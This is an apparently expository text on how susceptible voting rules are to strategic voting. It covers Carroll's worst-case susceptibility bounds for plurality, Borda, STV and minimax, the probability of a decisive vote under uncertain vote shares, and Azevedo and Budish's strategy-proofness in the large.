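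Carroll justifies judging a rule by its worst belief with a model in which a planner chooses a rule without knowing what voters believe. Each voter must give up at least ε in utility to lie. If σ, the most a voter can expect to gain by lying, is at most ε, everyone votes honestly. If σ is larger, the planner cannot exclude beliefs under which voters lie in the most damaging way, and she evaluates each rule by its worst case. This sharp threshold depends on a very pessimistic planner. Someone who thought that voters seldom expect a near-tie would care about more than the maximum gain.

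For plurality with three candidates, Carroll proves that the tied race above is the worst belief, so the susceptibility is exactly the chance of the most even split, about 0.80/√N. Suppose x of the others vote for A. The lie then works at only one division of the remaining N − x ballots between B and C. That division is more likely when x is larger, because fewer ballots have to balance, but x can be at most about N/3, since otherwise A wins. An odd number of ballots also cannot split evenly, so x must have the right parity, which usually happens only half the time. These two limits keep the chance to at most about ½√(3/(πN)), or 0.49/√N, unless almost nobody votes for A.

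The gain of 0.008 requires the voter to expect almost nobody to vote for A. If she expects even three of the 10,000 others to do so, the parity is right with probability 0.501, and her gain drops to 0.004.

With m candidates, Carroll places plurality's susceptibility between ½√(m/(πN)) and √(m/(πN)) for large N. It grows with m because a voter can believe that all the candidates are nearly level. B and C together then have only about 2N/m ballots, so a tie between them is more likely. With nine or more candidates, a voter can gain more from misreporting when all are nearly level than when two split the vote evenly.

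### Rules once thought resistant

One finding in Carroll's thesis was that several rules with a reputation for resisting manipulation are more susceptible than plurality. The later appendices give lower bounds for five of them and for the Borda count. Here are the limits for large N with six candidates:

| Rule | Winner | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Between 0.80/√N and 1.38/√N |
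| Borda | Most points | At least 1.60/√N |
| Black | The candidate who beats every rival head to head, or the Borda winner if there is none | At least 1.60/√N |
| Copeland | Most head-to-head wins | At least 1.60/√N |
| Fishburn | A candidate for whom no rival is beaten only by candidates who beat her too | At least 2.39/√N |
| Single transferable vote | Last one left after repeatedly dropping whoever has the fewest first places | At least 3.19/√N |
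| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat head to head | At least a constant times 1/N^(1/4) |

The comparison is less clear with fewer candidates. With three, the single transferable vote (instant-runoff voting, when there is one winner) is the only rule here whose bound is strictly above plurality's susceptibility. Borda and Copeland are at least as susceptible as plurality.

Under Borda, a voter can gain by burying a rival. Suppose every other voter ranks A and B in the top two places and is equally likely to put either first. The manipulating voter prefers A, then B, but moves B to the bottom of her ballot. Her honest ballot puts A one point ahead of B and the false one puts A ahead by m − 1, so the lie adds m − 2 points to A's margin. Each other voter who switches between A and B moves the margin by two, so the lie works at about (m − 2)/2 different splits of the other votes, each with probability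 √(2/(πN)). Similarly, Copeland's and Fishburn's rules have high bounds because a single ballot can change the result of any one of several close head-to-head contests, and the probabilities add up.

Under the single transferable vote, a voter can gain by lying to change which candidate is eliminated first. Suppose slightly more than a quarter of voters rank the candidates A, B, C, slightly more than a quarter rank them B, C, A, and slightly less than half rank them C, B, A. If A is eliminated first, her votes go to B, who narrowly wins. If B is eliminated first, C wins easily. A voter who ranks A, B, C can therefore gain by putting B first, which eliminates her favourite but elects her second choice. The lie helps if, among the other voters, A and B have equal numbers of first places or B has one more. The chance that either happens is about 1.13/√N, which is 41 per cent higher than plurality's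 worst case.

Each extra candidate multiplies this bound by √2, but the belief behind it is peculiar. With six candidates, the two smallest each have 1/32 of the first places and the rest have about 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so every later round is also nearly tied. The later rounds still have to go as planned, so the limit applies only to very large electorates.

Minimax is the only rule in the table whose gain shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. In Carroll's example, nearly half the voters rank A, D, B, C and nearly half rank C, B, A, D. One small group ranks A, C, B, D and another ranks D, B, A, C, each with an expected √N members. The voter's true ranking is A, B, C, D, and she lies by swapping B and C, which makes B's defeat by C one vote worse. When this lie can change the winner, A's worst defeat and B's worst defeat both include the whole C, B, A, D group, so which is worse depends on the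 sizes of the two small groups. With 10,000 voters, these groups have about 100 members each. The difference between their sizes varies by only about N^(1/4), and the chance that it takes the one value at which the lie works is of order 1/N^(1/4).

Carroll proves the bound with a constant of 0.00023, which is so small that the bound would exceed plurality's only in an electorate of hundreds of trillions. His proof uses loose estimates, however, and a normal approximation for the same belief gives about 0.096/N^(1/4). With four candidates, this is roughly equal to plurality's susceptibility at 10,000 voters. At a million voters it is 0.003, while plurality's is at most 0.0011. The slower rate of decline therefore matters at realistic sizes, if not in small elections.

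### Can a rule do better?

Carroll also constructs a three-candidate rule, pair-or-plurality, that has a lower susceptibility than plurality. If one candidate has very few first places, the rule holds a majority vote between the other two, counting the second choices of that candidate's supporters. If all three have substantial support, the rule is plurality, and in between it shifts gradually from one to the other. In the tied race between B and C, a voter who prefers A has no reason to lie, because her ballot counts toward her second choice. A voter can still gain by lying in races where A has real support, but the gain is at most about 0.49/√N.

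Much of the 39 per cent improvement comes from the tie-break. If a coin toss settled ties under plurality, the parity of A's vote would no longer matter and plurality's worst case would fall to the same 0.49/√N.

Much lower susceptibility is impossible for rules that meet some ordinary conditions. Suppose the belief shifts gradually, so that a share Δ of the electorate moves from one ranking to another. Carroll shows that the chance of a given candidate winning changes at a rate of n times the effect of one voter's switch between those rankings. If no voter can gain more than σ by that switch, the whole shift can raise the chance that one of her top candidates wins by at most about nΔσ.

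If the border between A winning and B winning is sharp, a belief under which A wins with probability above ¾ can be within a constant times 1/√N of one under which B does. Moving from the first belief to the second changes A's probability of winning by at least ½. This change is at most nΔσ, with Δ of order 1/√N, so σ is at least of order 1/√N.

This works only if the two rankings agree about A and B. If they disagree, switching between them may just express which of the two a voter prefers, and possibly no one gains by lying. Carroll proves that a border of the required kind always exists for rules that are Pareto efficient and monotone (raising the winner on a ballot never makes her lose). His proof examines electorates that mix the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, in which majority preferences can form a cycle. When only two of these rankings are present, Pareto efficiency leaves two possible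 winners, and monotonicity means that the winner changes at a single threshold.

| Conditions on an anonymous rule | Susceptibility at least |
|---|---|
| Monotone, unanimous (a candidate whom everyone ranks first wins), and dependent only on first places | The chance of the most even split, about 0.80/√N |
| Monotone and Pareto efficient | A constant times 1/√N, for large N |
| Unanimous and dependent only on first places | A constant times 1/N, for large N |
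| Deterministic, without the conditions above | Order 1/N^(3/2) |

By the first row, plurality with three candidates is the best possible rule of its kind. Carroll adds that a rule can attain the bound only if it elects any candidate who is the first choice of a majority. Pair-or-plurality falls below the bound because it also uses second choices.

Without monotonicity, a rule's winner could change back and forth over a wide band of vote shares, which would remove most of the strength of the averaging argument. A lower bound of order 1/N on the gain from lying still holds. Suppose the N other voters vote only for B or C, each choosing B with probability α, and α is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Every split from 0–N to N–0 then has the same probability, 1/(N + 1). If a lie helps at one more split than it hurts, its gain averaged over α is at least 1/(N + 1), so its gain must be at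 least that large for some α. The rest of the proof covers rules for which no lie helps at more splits than it hurts.

The last row comes from Leung and colleagues, who cite Carroll for it. Carroll's most general theorem requires only a weak form of unanimity: a candidate must win if all ballots are identical and rank her first. Some condition like this is necessary because a rule that always elects A has zero susceptibility. Ignoring constants, the three rates at 10,000 voters are 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001, so the weakest conditions allow much lower susceptibility than familiar rules achieve.

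### Borders that nobody can exploit

Susceptibility depends only on the worst point on the worst border. Wang and colleagues check whether any voter has a reason to lie when the vote is near each border, and with three candidates they find a sharp difference between rules.

Under both plurality and Borda, some voters can gain by misreporting their preferences at any border, where two candidates tie for first. Suppose A and B have 100 Borda points each and C has 70. A voter who ranks C, B, A can make B win outright by putting B first, and one who ranks A, B, C can make A win outright by putting B last. If A or B were instead two points behind the other, no single voter could gain by misreporting.

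Some borders are not exploitable under Condorcet methods, which elect any candidate who beats every rival head to head. Suppose A and B both beat C comfortably and are nearly level with each other. The winner is whichever of A and B the majority prefers. A voter already helps her preferred candidate of the two as much as she can by ranking that candidate higher, so a lie could only help the other. Plurality is exploitable here because a ballot with C first has no effect on the race between A and B.

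The exploitable borders of Condorcet methods are those next to majority cycles. In Carroll's three-candidate example for Copeland's rule, half the other voters rank B, A, C, a quarter rank A, C, B and a quarter rank C, B, A. B beats A, A beats C, and B and C tie. If a voter who prefers C, then B, then A votes honestly, she may make C beat B. That creates a cycle in which each candidate has one win, and A, her least favourite, wins the tie-break. If she instead ranks B above C, B beats both rivals and wins. Her chance of changing the outcome this way is √(2/(πN)), the same as the worst case for plurality.

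The two approaches therefore give different results for Condorcet methods without contradicting each other. Carroll's figure is high if there is any belief, however odd, at which a voter gains much by lying. Wang and colleagues attach probabilities to the profiles and find that the Kemeny–Young method is immune to strategic voting under most vote distributions when the electorate is large. This Condorcet method elects the top candidate in the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots. The researchers also found it largely strategy-proof on data from their online survey about the 2012 American presidential election. One survey is weak evidence of how often voters would be near a cycle. But the distinction between exploitable and safe borders doesn't depend on any probabilities, and Carroll's single number doesn't show it.

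### Counting honest copies

Berker and colleagues leave out probabilities as well as utilities when they ask how many extra honest ballots a lie is worth.

One of their examples shows how much the answer depends on the rule. With 101 voters and four candidates, it looks like this:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (the strategic voter) | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | D, A, B, C |
| 25 | B, C, D, A |
| 25 | C, D, A, B |
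| 49 | D, C, B, A |

D wins under both Borda and instant-runoff voting, with 225 Borda points to C's 224. If the strategic voter puts C first, C wins under both rules. Two more copies of her honest ballot would also elect C under Borda, since each gives C one point and D none. Under instant runoff, D still wins with 23 extra copies. At best, these delay A's elimination, after which they help B, and C is eliminated. To be sure of doing as well as she does by putting C first, she needs 100 copies, enough to elect A outright.

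Condorcet methods do not do much better than instant runoff. The worst case is at least (n − 1)/2 copies for every Condorcet method, n − 1 for Black's rule, and about n(m − 2)/(m − 1) for minimax. Borda's worst case is m − 2, which is much smaller in a large electorate.

Yet Borda's susceptibility is higher than plurality's once there are five candidates and the electorate is large. Burying a rival under Borda moves the margin by m − 2 points, so the lie works at more splits of the other votes than a lie under plurality does, which raises the susceptibility. But each honest copy of the ballot moves the margin by at least one point in the same direction, so m − 2 copies can replace the lie. Under plurality, a lie moves the margin between B and C by one vote, while honest ballots for A don't move it, so copies don't help until there are enough for A to win.

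As the electorate grows, plurality gets better by susceptibility but worse by the number of copies. With three candidates, going from 101 voters to 10,001 cuts its susceptibility from 0.08 to 0.008 and raises the number of copies from 50 to 5,000. Susceptibility depends on how often the lie matters. The number of copies measures how hard the lie is to replace when it does matter, and it is the same whether the voter expects a landslide or a tie.

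The worst case also helps voters with limited time decide whether to work out a clever ballot or bring like-minded people to the polls, a choice that expected gains do not address. Berker and colleagues model this choice as a game in which each voter either lies or casts k extra honest ballots. If k is at least the rule's worst case, voting honestly with the extra ballots is at least as good as lying, whatever the others do. Under Borda with four candidates, two extra ballots are enough for any electorate. This result is most useful where voters can acquire more votes, as shareholders do by buying shares.

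## A voter who is unsure of the vote shares

The voter in the earlier example ranks A first, C second and B last. She believes that each of the other voters will vote for B with probability p and for C otherwise. With a million other voters, the chance of a tie is 0.0008 if she is certain that p is exactly 0.5 and about 10⁻⁹⁰ if she is certain that it is 0.51. But one new poll could easily move her estimate of p by a percentage point.

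### Why nobody knows p

If p is 0.51 and a million people vote, B's share has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. Someone who is sure of p is therefore 95 per cent sure that B will get between 50.9 and 51.1 per cent. The estimate from a perfectly random poll of 1,000 people has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, about thirty times as much. *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote* (Chamberlain and Rothschild, 1981) contrasts a voter who is sure that p is 0.51 with one who thinks p lies between 0.49 and 0.53 and so gives both candidates a real chance of winning.

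If p is assumed to be known, the estimated value of a vote can be extremely small. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote*, quotes Jason Brennan's example in which a candidate's victory is worth $33 billion to the common good, 122,293,322 people vote, and each backs her with probability 0.505. One more vote for her is then worth about 5 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰ dollars. Ord (2023), in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, replies that this begs the question, because it assumes a close but untied election and then finds a tie unlikely. He adds that single votes have decided large elections, as in 1985, when control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, with 2,461,708 voters, came down to one vote in one province.

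*Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote* (Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui, 2016) describes older evidence from Lionel Penrose. If votes were independent coin tosses, the squared difference between the two sides' totals, divided by N, would average 1 over many elections. Penrose found a much larger average in 26 American presidential elections. Independent votes would also produce a large average if p differed between elections, but then a voter would have to guess p.

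### The 1/N law

Suppose the voter's uncertainty about p has a density f that is bounded and continuous at ½. Given p, the ballots are independent, so for an even N

Pr[tie] = ∫ C(N, N/2) · p^(N/2) · (1 − p)^(N/2) · f(p) dp,

where C(N, N/2) counts the ways to choose which half of the others vote for B, and the integral runs from 0 to 1.

If a voter has no idea what p is, so that f(p) = 1 everywhere, then for her every split of the ballots from 0–N to N–0 has the same chance, 1/(N + 1). To see why, suppose N + 1 points are drawn independently and uniformly at random from the interval from 0 to 1. The position of the first point drawn is p, and each other point counts as a vote for B if it lands to the left of the first. Given p, each does so independently with probability p, as in the model. The first point is equally likely to hold any of the N + 1 places in the order from left to right,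 so the number of votes for B is equally likely to be any number from 0 to N.

For any other f, look at the factor that multiplies f(p) in the integral. As a function of p it is a narrow peak at ½, about 1/(2√N) wide (one standard deviation), and the area under it is 1/(N + 1). In a large electorate f hardly changes across so narrow a peak, so

Pr[tie] ≈ f(½)/N.

The rates for a known p give the same answer. Near p = ½, the chance of a tie is about (0.80/√N) · exp(−2N(p − ½)²). This is a bell curve in p whose area is its height times 1.25/√N, which is (0.80 × 1.25)/N ≈ 1/N. Roughly, the chance that p is close enough to ½ to matter is of order 1/√N, and if it is, the chance of a tie is also of order 1/√N.

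According to Myatt's *A Rational Choice Theory of Voter Turnout* (2012), I. J. Good and Lawrence Mayer published this result in 1975, and Chamberlain and Rothschild rediscovered it. Fischer, in *The Probability of Being Decisive* (1999), complains that everyone had forgotten it in the meantime and gone on assuming known shares. Myatt's formula is f(½)/(2n) because he compares voting with staying at home, and one extra vote can only make or break a tie. The voter here compares a ballot for A with a ballot for C. Only an exact tie matters to her, and her choice then settles the election.

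If p is uniform on [0.49, 0.53], its density is 1/0.04 = 25. With a million other voters, the chance of a tie is 25/1,000,000, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. If p is known to be 0.51, the chance of a tie includes the factor exp(−2N(p − ½)²), which is e⁻²⁰⁰.

| Other voters | Chance of a tie, p = 0.5 | p = 0.51 | p uniform on [0.49, 0.53] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0011 | 0.0024 |
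| 100,000 | 0.0025 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00080 | 1 × 10⁻⁹⁰ | 0.000025 |

With 1,000 voters, it hardly matters whether she knows p, because the random variation in the ballots is as large as her uncertainty about p. Myatt therefore accepts independent draws as a model of a committee but not of a large electorate. If her utility scale is worth $10,000 and there are a million other voters, lying is worth about 25 cents to her when she is unsure of p, compared with $8 when she knows the race is tied.

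### How large the constant is

The law fixes the rate, but f(½) depends entirely on the forecast. For a normal forecast with a standard deviation of two points, f(½) is about 18 if the leader's expected share is 51 per cent, 0.9 if it is 55, and 0.00007 if it is 60. The chance of a tie can therefore be far below 1/N. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) gives the example of California, where between 15 and 20 million people vote in a presidential election and the chance of a tie is far below one in 20 million.

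Ord found a lower bound on the chance of a tie that depends on q, the underdog's chance of winning. The bound assumes only that the distribution of the vote share has a single peak. Then, on at least one side of the 50–50 point, the probability of a result never falls as the result gets closer to a tie. That side contains N/2 possible results and has a total probability of at least q. A tie is at least as likely as the average result on that side, so its probability is at least 2q/N. In the uniform example C wins a quarter of the time, which gives a lower bound of 1/(2N). The actual chance is fifty times higher because the voter has ruled out all the lopsided results over which Ord's worst case spreads the probability.

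When supporters of B and C turn out at different rates, the density must be evaluated at the split of preferences that produces a tied vote. If C's supporters are twice as likely to vote as B's, the votes tie when two thirds of the electorate prefer B, so f(⅔) replaces f(½). Myatt extends Good and Mayer's result to elections in which people may abstain, as does Evren's *Altruism and Voting* (2012), and the chance of being pivotal is still of order 1/N.

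### One draw for everybody

The uncertain voter's belief is a mixture of i.i.d. beliefs. In this mixture, p is drawn once, and the ballots are then drawn independently with that p. Because the ballots share one p, they are correlated, so the belief as a whole is not i.i.d.

Even a very slight correlation between ballots can matter. If p is uniform on [0.49, 0.53], the correlation between any two ballots is about 0.0005, but a million voters make half a trillion pairs, and the standard deviation of B's total rises from 500 votes under independence to about 11,600. Correlation that stays within small groups has much less effect. Le Breton and colleagues consider an electorate of couples, where each couple has its own p, uniform on [0, 1], and find that the chance of being pivotal is about 0.69/√N, compared with 0.80/√N for independent voters. When they divide the electorate into a fixed number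 of large groups, the chance falls to order 1/N.

A voter who sees no reason to tell the others apart has an exchangeable belief, which means that swapping any two voters' ballots leaves the probabilities unchanged. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which Myatt cites for the two-candidate case, every exchangeable belief about an unlimited sequence of voters is a mixture of i.i.d. beliefs. This can fail when the number of voters is finite. For example, a voter might be certain that exactly half of the million others will vote for B and consider every such half equally likely. That belief is exchangeable but is not a mixture of i.i.d. beliefs, and under it a tie is certain.

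### What carries over to mixtures

**Lemma.** Fix a voting rule and the number of voters. If no voter can gain more than ε from a false ranking under any i.i.d. belief, then the same is true under any mixture of i.i.d. beliefs.

To prove this, fix a true ranking, a utility function and a false ranking P′, and let d(φ) be the expected gain from reporting P′ when the others' ballots are independent draws from φ. Let π be the mixture's distribution over φ. By the law of total expectation, the expected gain from P′ under the mixture is the average of d(φ) over π. Every d(φ) is at most ε, so the average is too. This holds for every P′, including the best one.

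The proof also works for a smaller class of beliefs, as long as π draws only from that class. So uncertainty about the shares cannot raise a rule's susceptibility, and with three candidates no mixture lets a voter gain more than about 0.80/√N under plurality. Taking ε = 0 shows that if honesty is optimal under every i.i.d. belief in a class, it is also optimal under every mixture of them. Leung and colleagues use this to extend their results from coarse beliefs to distributions over them, such as a uniform distribution over a grid of values between 0.49 and 0.53.

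Replacing the continuous interval with a grid can change the chance of a tie, however. If each of 0.490, 0.491 and so on up to 0.530 has probability 1/41, the chance of a tie under plurality with a million other voters is almost the same as for the interval. With 100 million it is 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, about eight times the figure for the interval, because the grid puts positive probability on exactly 0.5, so for large N the chance falls only as 1/√N.

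A voter's expected gain from lying can be well below the average of what she could gain if she knew the vote shares φ, because she has to pick one ballot before she learns φ. Suppose a voter ranks C, B, A with utilities 1, 0.9 and 0, and thinks it equally likely that the others will split evenly between A and B or evenly between A and C. If there is a tie, a vote for B instead of C gains 0.9 in the first case and loses 1 in the second. She would vote for B if she knew she was in the first case, but since she doesn't know, she votes honestly for C.

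The exponential bound for plurality does not carry over in this way, because it requires a gap of at least g between the top two candidates, and a mixture may include beliefs with smaller gaps. For the uniform example with a million voters, take g = 0.005. With probability 0.125 the gap is smaller than g, and the best available bound on the chance of a tie is then 0.0008. Otherwise the exponential bound gives e^(−12.5), or 4 × 10⁻⁶. Together these limit the chance of a tie to about 10⁻⁴, which is four times the true figure and far larger than e⁻²⁰⁰. The chance of a tie shrinks exponentially for every p in the mixture except ½, but the mixture's chance shrinks only like 1/N because the exponential rate falls to zero as p approaches ½.

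### Whether to desert a third candidate

Uncertainty also affects how a supporter of a trailing third candidate should vote. With known shares of 45, 40 and 15 per cent, C's supporter had an overwhelming case for voting B, because the chance of C tying for first became negligible compared with the chance of an A–B tie. With uncertain shares, the ratio between these chances instead approaches a constant. Myatt shows that for three candidates the chance of any particular set of totals is about h/N², where h is the density of the voter's belief at the corresponding shares. About N/6 sets of totals put any given pair of candidates level in first place, so each kind of tie has a chance of order 1/N.

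Suppose that C's supporter started with no idea of the shares (a uniform density over the triangle) and then asked 17 random voters, of whom eight named A, seven B and two C. Her expected shares are again 45, 40 and 15 per cent. In a large electorate, she should consider an A–C tie for first about 5 per cent as likely as an A–B tie, and a B–C tie about 4 per cent as likely. B–C ties count double because switching from C to B moves the margin between them by two votes, so she should vote for B only if B is worth more than about 0.12 to her. If she had asked nobody, all three ties would be equally likely and she should vote for C whatever B is worth. The threshold would fall with a larger sample but not with a larger electorate. This fits the returns in which some supporters of a trailing candidate switch and many do not, although we cannot tell from those returns how uncertain the voters were.

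### Estimates from real elections

Counts of near-ties provide direct evidence for the 1/N rate. In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, Mulligan and Hunter examined two sets of American returns, one from state legislature races, and found that the frequency of one-vote margins is inversely related to election size over a wide range of sizes. Among the smallest elections, however, the frequency rises with size.

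There have been too few presidential elections to estimate the chance of a decisive vote by counting past ties, so researchers use forecasts. A vote is decisive if the voter's state is tied and the winner needs that state's electoral votes. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, put the chance at about 1 in 10 million for a close election such as that of 1992, varying roughly tenfold among states. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, did the calculation a week before the 2008 election and got 1 in 60 million for the average voter and about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

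Pierre-Antoine Kremp repeated the calculation for 2016. He simulated the election many times, kept the runs in which a state's electoral votes were critical, and estimated the density of the state's vote margin at zero in those runs. This is the 1/N law with the density measured in votes instead of shares.

| State | Its electoral votes are critical | Tie, if they are | Vote is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
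| New Hampshire | 4% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Pennsylvania | 17% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Ohio | 7% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 million |
| California | 61% | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 7 billion |
| Oklahoma | 3% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 30 billion |

Gelman (2016), who suggested the exercise to Kremp, considers the one-in-a-million figures solid and those around one in a billion speculative. The smaller figures depend on the far tail of the forecast, where Kremp's choice of a heavy-tailed distribution matters a good deal.

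Readers of Gelman's page objected that courts and recounts settle very close elections. He replied that one vote can trigger the recount. Ord argues more precisely that a recount replaces one decisive total with a range of totals, at each of which an extra vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning, and that these increases add up to about the same effect. A suggestion that is harder to answer was that cheats push near-ties apart, which lowers the density of the vote share near a tie, the value the law uses. Gelman thinks this might reduce the chance of a decisive vote from 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million, which seems right unless somebody is nearly certain to cheat in every close race.

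A chance of order 1/N matters little on a fixed utility scale, but the scale can grow with the population if voters care about other people. Myatt imagines a voter in a population of a million who thinks her candidate would be worth $250 a year to each citizen for five years, and who gives other people's welfare one ten-thousandth of the weight of her own. The result is then worth $125,000 to her. At the 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of a tie in the uniform example, voting for her second choice would be worth about $3. With ten million people, the stakes are ten times larger and the chance is ten times smaller, so the gain is still about $3.

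## Why the gain vanishes for every anonymous rule under a fixed belief

Under plurality, the expected gain from a false ballot falls either exponentially or roughly in proportion to 1/√N or 1/N, depending on the voter's belief. The gain also falls to zero under every other anonymous rule, provided that the voter's belief is i.i.d. with full support and stays fixed as the electorate grows. This follows from a theorem that Azevedo and Budish proved with markets in mind.

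The theorem concerns mechanisms, which are functions that take everyone's reports and give each participant an outcome, such as a school place or some goods at a price. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for every i.i.d. belief with full support and every ε > 0, there is an n₀ such that nobody gains more than ε from a false report when n₀ or more people take part. n₀ may depend on the belief.

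A uniform-price auction passes this test, but a pay-as-bid auction does not. Because winners pay what they bid, even a bidder with no effect on the market-clearing price wants to bid less than the goods are worth to her.

### Envy and influence

Suppose that a participant's true report is P, that she considers submitting P′, and that all the others report independently according to φ. Let c be the list of counts, which records how many of the n participants, herself included, submit each report. Write Pr[c | P] for the chance of c if she submits P, and u_P(c) for her utility from whatever the mechanism gives to people who submit P when the counts are c. Her gain from the lie is

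Σ Pr[c | P] · (u_P′(c) − u_P(c)) + Σ (Pr[c | P′] − Pr[c | P]) · u_P′(c),

where both sums run over all possible counts. Azevedo and Budish call the first sum envy. It is how much more she likes what the P′ people get than what the P people get, at the same counts. The second sum is her influence, the gain she makes by shifting the chances of the different counts. Their theorem is that if a mechanism never gives anyone a reason for envy, it is strategy-proof in the large. For any r > 0, however small, the gain is then at most C · n^(−1/2+r), where the constant C depends on φ and r.

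The Boston mechanism, which many cities have used to allocate school places, is not strategy-proof in the large because of envy. Each school first admits the students who listed it first, by lottery if there are too many, and only then considers students who listed it second. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Supplementary Appendix to "Strategy-proofness in the Large"*, consider two schools, each with places for a sixth of the students. Two thirds of the students list A first and one third list B first. In a large city both schools fill up in the first round, so a student gets into A with probability 1/4 if she lists A first, and into B with probability 1/2 if she lists B first.

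Suppose her utility is 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for no place. Listing A first is worth 0.25 to her and listing B first is worth 0.4, so she gains 0.15 by lying, whether the city has 6,000 students or 6 million. Her own report hardly changes anyone's chances, so almost the whole gain is envy of the students who listed B. Azevedo and Budish cite research by Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, who found that some Boston parents ranked a less popular school high, while others wasted their top choices on schools they had little chance of getting.

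### How far one report shifts the counts

The proof in Azevedo and Budish (2018), *Appendix to "Strategy-Proofness in the Large"*, bounds influence by comparing the chance of the same counts under the two reports. Suppose c contains k reports of P and k′ reports of P′. If she submitted P, the others supplied k − 1 of the former and k′ of the latter. If she submitted P′, they supplied k and k′ − 1. Everything else in the two multinomial probabilities is the same, and dividing one by the other leaves

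Pr[c | P′] / Pr[c | P] = (k′/φ(P′)) / (k/φ(P)).

In an election with three candidates, a voter believes that each of the 10,000 other voters is equally likely to submit any of the six rankings. She expects about 1,667 ballots of each kind. A total count of 1,700 ballots for P′ and 1,650 for P is only 3 per cent more likely if she submits P′ than if she submits P, because the random variation in the other ballots is much larger than the effect of her own.

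Let Δ be the sum of |Pr[c | P′] − Pr[c | P]| over all counts. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so her influence is at most Δ. To bound Δ, fix a small margin δ and call the counts typical if the shares of P and P′ are both within δ + 1/n of φ(P) and φ(P′). For typical counts the ratio above differs from 1 by at most a constant K times δ + 1/n. By Hoeffding's inequality, counts that are not typical have a total probability of at most 4 · exp(−2(n − 1)δ²), whichever report she submits. Adding the pieces gives

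Δ ≤ K(δ + 1/n) + 8 · exp(−2(n − 1)δ²).

A larger δ raises the first term and lowers the second. If δ is 1/√n, the exponential stays near e⁻² and the bound is above 1, which is useless. So δ has to shrink slightly more slowly than 1/√n, and Azevedo and Budish choose n^(−1/2+r). The exponential then vanishes faster than any power of 1/n, and the first term gives the rate in the theorem.

With six equally likely rankings and 10,000 voters, δ = 0.02 gives a bound on Δ of about 0.28. The true value is about 0.028. One can find it, and get rid of r, by a direct calculation. Let M be the number of other voters who submit either P or P′. Given M, the number who submit P′ is binomial, and the lie adds one to it. Binomial probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall, so a shift of one place can raise the probability of any set of counts by at most the height of the peak. For large N that height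 is about

0.40 · √((1/φ(P) + 1/φ(P′))/N),

which is half of Δ. If the only two possible ballots are P and P′ and each has probability ½, this is 0.80/√N, the same as the chance of a tie in the evenly divided plurality race. With six equally likely rankings it is 1.38/√N, or 0.014 with 10,000 other voters.

The bound is attained by a rule that elects A if P′ has more ballots than P and elects B otherwise. If the voter ranks A first, submitting P′ instead of P changes the winner from B to A whenever the others cast either equally many ballots for P′ and P or one more for P′, which happens with probability 1.38/√N.

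### Every anonymous voting rule passes

In an election, a voter who submitted P gets the same winner as one who submitted P′, so u_P(c) = u_P′(c) for all counts c, and envy is exactly zero. The gain from lying comes entirely from influence, and the bound on influence does not depend on the rule. Every anonymous voting rule is therefore strategy-proof in the large.

Azevedo and Budish draw this conclusion themselves, adding that voting rules pass trivially because in the limit no voter affects the outcome. The result also covers randomised rules, since all voters face the same lottery, and rules that change with the size of the electorate, such as plurality when n is even and the Borda count when n is odd. It extends to voters who are unsure of the vote shares, as long as they consider only finitely many full-support distributions, because the largest n₀ among those distributions then works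 for the mixture.

Without anonymity, a voter's gain from lying can stay large in an electorate of any size. For example, a rule could elect whichever candidate voter 1 ranks last. But *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, 2000) shows that in general collective decisions, the number of people who can change the probability of the outcome by more than a given amount has a limit that does not depend on N.

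Azevedo and Budish extend the theorem beyond anonymous rules to mechanisms that treat members of different groups differently, provided that nobody can lie about her group. An election in which states have different weights is one example. For a voter in a given state, φ(P) is then the probability that a random voter lives in that state and submits P. If the state has one voter in 500 and its residents are equally likely to submit any of six rankings, the bound with 150 million voters is about 0.0025, compared with 0.0001 if the rule ignored states.

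Azevedo and Budish suggest that the criterion is not useful for elections. They propose a stricter version, which also requires that, for every type of participant, honesty be better than some false report under some belief, by an amount that does not vanish as the number of participants grows. A uniform-price auction meets this requirement, because a bidder who wants the goods at the going price loses them if she bids too low, however many others take part. No anonymous voting rule meets it, because a voter in a huge electorate loses almost nothing by lying, for the same reason that she gains almost nothing.

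### The parity rule

One anonymous rule elects A if an even number of voters rank A first, and B otherwise. Under this rule, every voter is pivotal at every profile, because moving A into or out of first place changes the winner. The general upper bound on the expected gain is the probability of being pivotal, which is 1, so the bound gives no information.

Under an i.i.d. belief, the gain is nevertheless tiny. Let p be the probability that another voter puts A first, and let X be the number of others who do. In an appendix, Carroll proves that

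Pr[X is even] = (1 + (1 − 2p)^N)/2,

by expanding ((1 − p) + p)^N and ((1 − p) − p)^N with the binomial theorem and adding them, which cancels the terms for odd X. The formula gives the voter's influence directly. With her ballot she decides whether A wins when X is even or when X is odd, and these two chances differ by |1 − 2p|^N.

In the closer of the two earlier races, each of 10,000 other voters puts A first with probability 0.435. Under the parity rule, the best lie for the supporter of C who ranks B second and A last is to put A first. This raises B's chance of winning by 0.13^10,000, which is below 10⁻⁸⁸⁶⁰. Under plurality, her lie works with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴. Judged by the expected gain from lying at this belief, the parity rule is better than plurality by thousands of orders of magnitude.

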